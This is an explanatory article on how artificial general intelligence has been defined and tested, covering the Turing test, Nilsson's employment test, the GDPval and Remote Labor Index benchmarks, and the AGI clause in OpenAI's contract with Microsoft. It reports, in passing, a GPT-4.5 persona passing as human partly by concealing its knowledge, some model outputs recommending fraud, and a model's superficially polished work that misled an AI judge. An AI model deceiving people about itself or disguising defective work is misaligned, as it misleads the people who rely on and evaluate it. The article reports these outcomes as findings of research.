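# Defining artificial general intelligence: the competing tests, and why PhD-level exams were proposed as one

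## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, human-level ability. Researchers, companies and governments use the term without agreeing on how broad the ability must be or which humans it should be compared with. Each definition implies its own test, and a system can pass some tests while failing others.

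The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. The examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Gubrud did not require consciousness or any competence that the job did not need.

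The term spread from a second coinage. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, which they planned to call "Real AI". As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005.

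Under the book's definition, an AGI has some self-understanding and control over itself, solves varied problems in varied settings, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. The book emphasized this last ability, whereas Gubrud emphasized replacing people at work. Much of the later argument about AGI is between these two emphases.

Goertzel also wanted a name that researchers could unite under. Most AI research at the time was on narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. "Strong AI" was one possible name for the alternative, but it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel recalled organising a first AGI workshop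 in Bethesda in 2006 and a full conference in Memphis in 2008. At the workshop he found that many AI researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject to protect their reputations.

Outsiders saw the term differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, described it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told the magazine that it was "a pejorative" that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She added that some of the supposedly narrow projects later helped advance machine intelligence. Even Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system is better at some problems than at others.

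### Turing's game and the 2025 result

Recognising an AGI requires an operational definition, which specifies what to measure and what result counts as meeting it. The classic example for machine intelligence comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), long before the term AGI. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to pick the human.

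Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks very differently from people, but replied that this objection does not matter if a machine does play well. By that reasoning, passing is evidence of intelligence even though failing proves little. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

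The first solid evidence of a pass in the three-party game came 75 years later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with bare instructions and with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators judged each system to be the human, across 1,023 games.

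| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. In this three-party game the two scores add up to 100%, so the real people scored 27%. The 67% score for real humans that some accounts set beside the 73% comes from an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). In that experiment each judge talked to a single partner, and GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and real people 67%.

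Whether GPT-4.5 without the persona passed depends on the pass mark. Interrogators picked the real human 64% of the time, which is within Turing's 70% limit. But Jones and Bergen did not count this as a robust pass, because their criterion was whether interrogators could beat chance, and the undergraduate interrogators did.

Passing did not settle whether the machine was intelligent. The experimenters call the game a test of humanlikeness and say it does not test intelligence directly. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so the winning prompt told the model that it lacked broad knowledge of the world and should not pretend to have it. The model therefore passed partly by hiding its ability.

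Jones and Bergen argue that the model could not have won through superficial tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. They also think it does not matter that people wrote the persona, since a developer could train a model to behave that way by default. This is a fair defence of the claim about humanlikeness, but it does little to show general ability, because five minutes of small talk require so little of it.

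### The choices behind any verdict

Turing's paper left several details of the game open, including whether the judges should be experts. Anyone defining AGI has more to decide. They have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the score that counts as a match, and the tools and time allowed. They also have to decide whether physical work counts, whether the system must learn during the test, and whether ability is enough even if nobody has put the system to use.

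Physical work used to count as part of general intelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The best-known physical criterion is the coffee test, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. People usually credit it to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who seems to have meant different things by it at different times. In an interview that the blog Charcoal Design quotes, he predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could do so in his own house. In January 2024 the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot that had learned to work a Keurig coffee machine from videos. The coffee test demands much more, since the robot would have to find the machine, the coffee and a mug in an unfamiliar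 kitchen.

Mitchell writes in Scientific American that physical tasks dropped out of common definitions of AGI once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Turing had left bodies out on principle, because he saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The later change looks more like redefining the goal to fit the areas where progress was happening. The narrower definition may still be the right one, but a claim of "human-level" ability now usually covers only desk work.

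The choice of people to compare a system with can alone reverse the verdict. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions about drug interactions correctly, while a sample of ordinary adults averages 35 and a group of hospital pharmacists averages 88. The system passes if the definition requires the level of a typical adult, but fails if it requires the level of people who do this for a living. If the stricter standard covered every field, a system would have to be more capable than any human who has ever lived, because specialists are ordinary adults outside their own field, as the pharmacists would be on questions about tax law.

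The human baseline is the score a specified group of people gets on the same tasks as the AI system, under specified conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other definitions use skilled workers or experts, and DeepMind's earlier scheme of levels has several grades of performance instead of a single threshold.

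A definition also has to settle how to combine scores across abilities. AI systems tend to be very strong in some abilities and weak in others, so a high average can hide a serious weakness. If the system must instead match people in every ability, it would fail because of a single weakness.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "human-level" is not a well-defined property, and is therefore "not a definitional criterion but a sociological comparison". People differ in schooling, culture and the tools they have, and there is no standard set of tasks on which to average their performance. Majumdar argues that even a fixed baseline would not help, because people are not general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and succeed at much else because their surroundings have prepared them for it.

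Majumdar instead defines whether an agent A is an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a scoring rule Π, and a budget B of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The agent's generality is its average score under Π, within B, on tasks drawn from μ. The central theorem shows that changing μ can change the verdict. If the agent does better on one task than on another, a tester can set the passing score between its two scores. The agent then passes if μ puts all its weight on the first task and fails if μ puts it all on the second. "A is an AGI" therefore has no definite meaning until T, μ, Π and B are specified.

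That much is sound, though modest. Tallness is also relative to a group, and people use the word sensibly once they know whether they are discussing children or basketball players. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict, but the proof does not fully support this, because tiny changes can only affect a system already at the limit of allowed failures. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%, the mix has to shift by more than three percentage points towards the failed tasks before the verdict changes.

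Tools and time belong to Majumdar's budget B, and in practice they are hard to pin down. A model under test runs inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can score higher with a better harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use, and giving the human sample the same instructions and tools. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A test that scores only the final answer also ignores time. It gives the same score to a system that fixes a software bug in one minute and one that takes six hours, even though the faster system is worth more.

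Whether a system must learn during the test depends on which kind of intelligence one means. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that prior knowledge does not answer. Reciting standard chess openings uses crystallized intelligence, while working out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it uses fluid intelligence. Both are part of the model of human abilities that Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll developed, which Fortune (2026) describes as the one with the most empirical support. A vast store of crystallized ability may satisfy someone who thinks of AGI as a replacement for workers, but someone who follows Goertzel's book will want to see fluid ability too.

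It is harder to tell whether a machine has remembered an answer or worked it out than it is with a person. AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem that researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can get a hard question right by remembering the answer. Mitchell similarly complains that a good score on the SAT or the bar exam does not distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that can apply what it has learned. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items stay private so that developers cannot train models on them.

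Even a secret test can become saturated, meaning that top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. If two systems score 97% and 98%, the gap may come from a few badly worded questions. Saturation shows that systems have mastered the test's tasks, but whether that amounts to AGI depends on whether those tasks were the right ones.

Finally, a definition has to settle whether it concerns what a system can do or what it does in use. Burnell and colleagues think tests of cognitive ability cannot replace trying a system on the actual work, where its tendency to take risks and how it deals with people also affect the outcome. Some definitions are ambiguous on this point. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which could mean systems that would outperform people in a fair trial or systems that employers already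 use.

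## The argument that doing people's jobs is enough: Nilsson's employment test and benchmarks of paid work

Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI was already based on replacing people at work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, made this idea into a test. His AI Magazine article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. The test would also measure progress, as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

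Nilsson took sample jobs from the classifications of America's Job Bank. They include paralegal, computer programmer and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor, so the test covers much more than desk work. As MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out, he began by requiring programs to do the jobs but ended by requiring only the capability to automate them, so a system can pass even if nobody employs it. His reason, it adds, was partly that many present jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did.

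Goertzel, whose book had emphasized learning, accepted Nilsson's statement as a working goal. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Goertzel wrote with eleven others, argues that human intelligence is too varied for any fine-grained measure of AGI. It instead adopts a "pragmatic, high-level goal" from Nilsson's abstract, which says that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Nilsson argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than writing a separate program for each one. This combines Gubrud's emphasis on work with Goertzel's emphasis on learning.

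IBM's Watson showed why the learning mattered. It had just beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!, but moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming. Adams and colleagues compared such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

### From doing the work to having the intelligence

Set out in steps, the argument for calling such a system an AGI runs like this:

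1. Paid jobs, taken together, draw on the abilities that people mean by intelligence, such as understanding language, reasoning, planning, learning and dealing with others.
2. Employers and clients already judge whether someone does a job well enough.
3. They judge by the work, and need no theory of how the worker's mind produces it.
4. A system that does the whole range of jobs to the same standard must have those abilities, however it works inside.
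5. Such a system is therefore an AGI.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things" (quoted by the Foresight Institute).

That answer shows that a human-level system should be able to do the jobs, but the argument also needs the converse, that a system able to do the jobs is at human level. Similar inferences from performance to general ability have failed before. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, and in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a grandmaster-level program to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. MIRI cites both predictions and notes that by 2013 machines had been ahead of the best human players for about fifteen years, with no AGI in sight. It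 also gives the example of Google's driverless cars, which relied on highly precise road maps to do an impressive task without the general ability that a person would bring to it.

Testing a wide range of jobs helps guard against this. A trick that wins at chess is useless for counselling a couple or planning a conference, and engineers seem unlikely to find a separate trick for each of thousands of jobs, though it is not impossible. MIRI describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, and argues that it would not be generally intelligent because it could not deal with arbitrary new problems. A big enough bundle might still pass a test based on a fixed list of jobs. Nilsson's demand for one educable system excludes the bundle, but only by considering how the system is built, which the argument was meant to avoid. A tester can exclude it without looking inside by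 choosing jobs that are not on any list the developers have seen.

Employers are also used to judging people, so they take basic human abilities for granted. A firm that gives a bookkeeper a two-hour trial assumes that someone who can reconcile the accounts will also remember next week what the client said today. With an AI system, that assumption may be false. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, makes the same point about human tests in general, whose designers assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. The remedy is to judge long stretches of real work instead of a short sample.

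Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed testing AI systems on jobs that are kept secret until the test. In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", the candidate is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Because developers don't know the task in advance, they cannot tune a model to it. Ng thinks they do tune models, at least indirectly, to every published benchmark.

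Ng wanted to reduce hype about AGI, and he would be content if every system failed his test. He complains that companies justify predictions of AGI within a few quarters by lowering the standard for what counts as AGI, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund.

Ng's proposal is a good revision of the employment test for remote work, but Ng does not say how many jobs a judge should try or how many judges there should be. One successful week in a call centre shows that a system can learn call-centre work, but to show generality it would have to succeed with many judges who choose very different jobs. Each trial takes days and needs a skilled professional for comparison.

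### Objections to the standard

No single person can do half of all jobs, so a test that covers most occupations, or a definition like OpenAI's, seems to describe something well above human level. MIRI suggests running the employment test as a series of vocational exams, like the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this would be a bit "unfair" because probably nobody could pass a long list of them, but replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. An AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep could complete that training.

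This reply changes the comparison from what people can do to what they could learn to do. The standard is still superhuman in one respect, because nobody has those extra lifetimes, so a machine that learned exactly as well and as fast as a bright person would fail. This is a problem for the employment test only as a definition. Meeting an excessive standard is still sufficient, just as swimming the English Channel shows that someone can swim, even though most swimmers could not do it. As with Turing's game, passing is therefore strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing proves little.

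Splitting jobs into tasks causes more problems, because a system can do many of the tasks in a job without being able to do the job. Nilsson refers to jobs in his criterion but to tasks in his abstract. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two occupations with many routine tasks that computers could take over. Employment of accounting clerks fell 32% and their wages rose 39%, while employment of inventory clerks rose 175% and their wages fell 13%. Neither occupation disappeared, and counting the automated tasks would not have shown whether employment and wages would rise or fall in either one.

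Even when a machine seems to do a whole task, people usually take on new subtasks to keep it working, as workers once oiled the machines that had replaced them. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, calls this "incomplete automation". Today the extra work can be harder to see, and customers sometimes do it unpaid, as when they enter their own orders on a phone.

The reply is to count only whole jobs, from the client's request to a result the client accepts, and to treat any human help as a failure. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the test slow and expensive and rules out most of the evidence that companies cite.

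Employment could stay high even after a machine had passed Nilsson's test, so counting lost jobs would not be a substitute for the test. *What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why people might keep paid work even if AI did every useful task more productively. People could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they give up less by doing them than the machines would. Customers may prefer some things done by a person, and some decisions may seem to require human moral judgement. These possibilities are a good reason for Nilsson's move from actual automation to the capability for it.

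A system might also be able to do today's jobs but unable to learn new ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, illustrates this with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but could not learn the new jobs those people retrained for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that clients were already shifting their demand and asking for new combinations of skills.

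Mazeika and colleagues reply that an AI able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have, and so could take on new jobs as they arose. This reply depends mostly on the condition that the AI does not overfit. Overfitting means learning the particular examples in training instead of something that carries over to new ones, so a system that avoided it would almost by definition cope with some novelty. Someone who considers learning the essence of intelligence will want it tested directly. Ng's surprise job with a training period would do that, but the main benchmarks of paid work measure only how well a system does samples of existing jobs.

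### GDPval: documents judged by professionals

OpenAI built GDPval to measure AI on economically valuable work before its effects appear in economic statistics. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mostly of computer work. An occupation met that condition if computer work made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The method excludes the dishwashers and roofers' helpers on Nilsson's list.

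Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 tasks and based its main results on those. Publishing them lets other researchers check the work, but risks the tasks ending up in models' training data.

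To grade a model, the researchers gave professionals in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled results, and asked them to rank the results. Each comparison took more than an hour. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead.

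Graders rated the work of the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 over about fifteen months of releases. Claude did best on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Each professional worked only in their own field, so a model that scores near 50% across all 44 occupations has a breadth that no person has.

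It does not follow that the models could have replaced the professionals half the time. Somebody still has to find out which half of the results are good, and Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what that costs. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result falls short. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time the expert needs for the review, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, so with a win rate of 39% the total comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or roughly 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one without it. With GPT-4o the expert would have been slower than working alone. The calculation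 is somewhat hard on the models, because people's work needs reviewing too. On the other side, it ignores the cost of disasters, and experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

The tasks are also tidier than a job, because each request contains everything the worker needs to know, and nobody has to talk to a colleague or learn a company's private software. The researchers also tried cutting the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it had trouble working out what was missing, and that work is a large part of many jobs.

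### The Remote Labor Index: projects a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and bought samples of their past work, then added some projects from elsewhere. After filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

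Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were mostly the cheaper ones.

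Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. The failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The systems did well on some sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of results would agree 94% of the time. The researchers audited every result that evaluators marked as a success, so the low scores are unlikely to include many false passes. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and more of the decisions become close calls.

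### Why the launch scores were so far apart

Both papers appeared in October 2025, and they tested several of the same models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly freelancers, in 23 categories |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, web apps |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
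| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators acting as a client |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best model at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

A reader could conclude from the left column that AI was about to match professionals, or from the right that it was nearly useless for paid work. Both benchmarks count a result as a success when it equals or beats a professional's, so most of the gap comes from the work tested rather than the scoring. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, at which language models were already good. The projects in their own benchmark often required a system to operate design software, look at what it had made and correct it. Models were weak at this. Consistent with that weakness, their few successes included reports and charts.

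Longer tasks are not consistently harder for models. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the human working time rose. Models finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet failed at work that is quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music. They also failed at testing a game by playing it in real time.

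The two results were compatible because they came from different parts of the economy, and the outcome changed with the mix of tasks, as one would expect from Majumdar's argument.

### The scores in 2026

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in the first nine months or so after launch, to nearly one project in six. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the first published figure for Fable 5 as 16.1%.

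Some of that rise may come from the harness, which had improved along with the models. Each model now worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A separate AI critic checked the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. These conditions are reasonable for testing what a system can do, but they make the comparison with October 2025 less direct.

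The July update also shows why human judges still matter. The researchers built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. One project called for images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model underneath was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge had to open the file in the right program, which the AI judge could not do reliably.

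Progress on GDPval is harder to express as a share of work done. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a version called GDPval-AA that ranks models with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, over 100 points more than Fable 5, according to the newsletter item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. But this lead is over another model, so it doesn't show how far AI has improved on the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved against professionals.

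Models also score highly on benchmarks that cover narrower ranges of work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and the company's leaderboard shows Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP, as OpenAI chose them, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their GDPx benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models but wrong for the employment test, which depends on breadth and counts dull jobs as much as glamorous ones. Even within these fields, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came top overall in November 2026, did badly at software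 engineering.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's test of AI agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even very high scores would not show that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end.

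Epoch then ran a test closer to what an employer does. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. The following month Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements still needs someone to finish it, so a rubric score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the tasks alone.

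## OpenAI's charter definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's definition of AGI covers the whole economy, whereas benchmarks of paid work test samples of jobs. The company published the definition in its charter in April 2018. A year later it signed a contract with Microsoft that used almost the same words to determine which OpenAI technologies Microsoft could sell. From 2019 to 2026, legal rights and a good deal of money therefore depended on what counted as AGI.

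### What the charter leaves open

The OpenAI charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and almost every term in that definition can be read in more than one way.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that a person has to guide at every step, but it sets no minimum level of autonomy. Suppose a system prepares a company's tax return alone and an accountant then signs it. The system is not very autonomous if the accountant has to catch its mistakes, but it may be if the signature is only a legal requirement. The plural "systems" could also let a collection of specialised programs qualify together, like the "Kludge AI" that MIRI refused to call generally intelligent.

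The charter requires AGI to "outperform humans", a stricter standard than that of the main benchmarks of paid work, which count a tie as a success. But the charter does not specify which humans, or whether speed and cost matter as well as quality. On GDPval, for example, GPT-5 worked faster than the experts but fell short of them on quality. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. This definition is easier to meet than the charter's because it leaves out manual work and accepts a tie.

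"Most" means more than half, but the charter does not specify whether to measure work by jobs, wages or something else. Imagine an economy of 100 people, in which 40 office workers earn $100,000 a year each and 60 manual workers earn $40,000 each. An AI system outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers. It therefore outperforms humans in only 40% of jobs. But those jobs account for $4 million of the $6.4 million in total wages, or 62.5%, so the system counts as an AGI if work is measured by wages.

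"Economically valuable work" seems to leave out a parent looking after a child, unless that care is valued at what a nanny would charge. The set of valuable work also changes over time. If AI made translation almost free, translation would make up a smaller share of the economy by value, and a system that excelled at it would get less credit. Measuring against the economy of a fixed year would avoid this, but the charter does not name one.

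This vagueness did little harm in a mission statement. The charter tied one promise to AGI, that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building it first. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but planned to work out the details case by case. A contract about money needed a more precise definition.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

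When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later stated on its web page about its corporate structure that the board of its controlling nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system.

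The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract repeats the charter's definition but refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular. That wording would have made it harder for a bundle of separate programs to qualify. Otherwise, the definition left open the same questions as the charter's.

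The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the nonprofit's control. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 passage in which the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined how that might go. In Levine's scenario, OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity, and the investors have no legal recourse.

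Both companies had a stake in whether AGI was declared. OpenAI could gain by declaring it early, and Microsoft could gain by denying that any system qualified. Before October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could make the decision, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, reported during the 2025 contract talks that Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI. The title quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had used the phrase on a podcast that February when discussing companies that announce they have reached AGI. Nadella's preferred benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year.

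Court filings examined by GeekWire show that Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money from OpenAI's limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, so the AGI clause became a bargaining point.

### The reported profit threshold

In 2023 the two companies reportedly added a financial condition. The Information, a technology news site, described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits, enough to pay its first investors, including Microsoft, the maximum they were due.

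The figure came from OpenAI's financial structure, not from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, remarked in a 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. California Insider reports that a January 2023 Microsoft memo, which came up at the Musk trial, put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money invested. From 2025, the target would rise by 20% a year on top of inflation until OpenAI met it, and four such increases would double it.

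The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* makes clear that the $100 billion profit condition came on top of the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. It is therefore not quite right to say, as some people did, that the companies had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. A hugely profitable advertising product, for example, would not have been an AGI. The condition also concerned the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast earnings instead of reading them off the accounts. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

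The profit threshold makes sense as protection for investors, since OpenAI could not have invoked AGI to end their rights until it could pay them in full. But it is poor evidence of a machine's abilities, because profits also depend on prices, costs and competitors. An AGI with five equally good rivals might earn very little.

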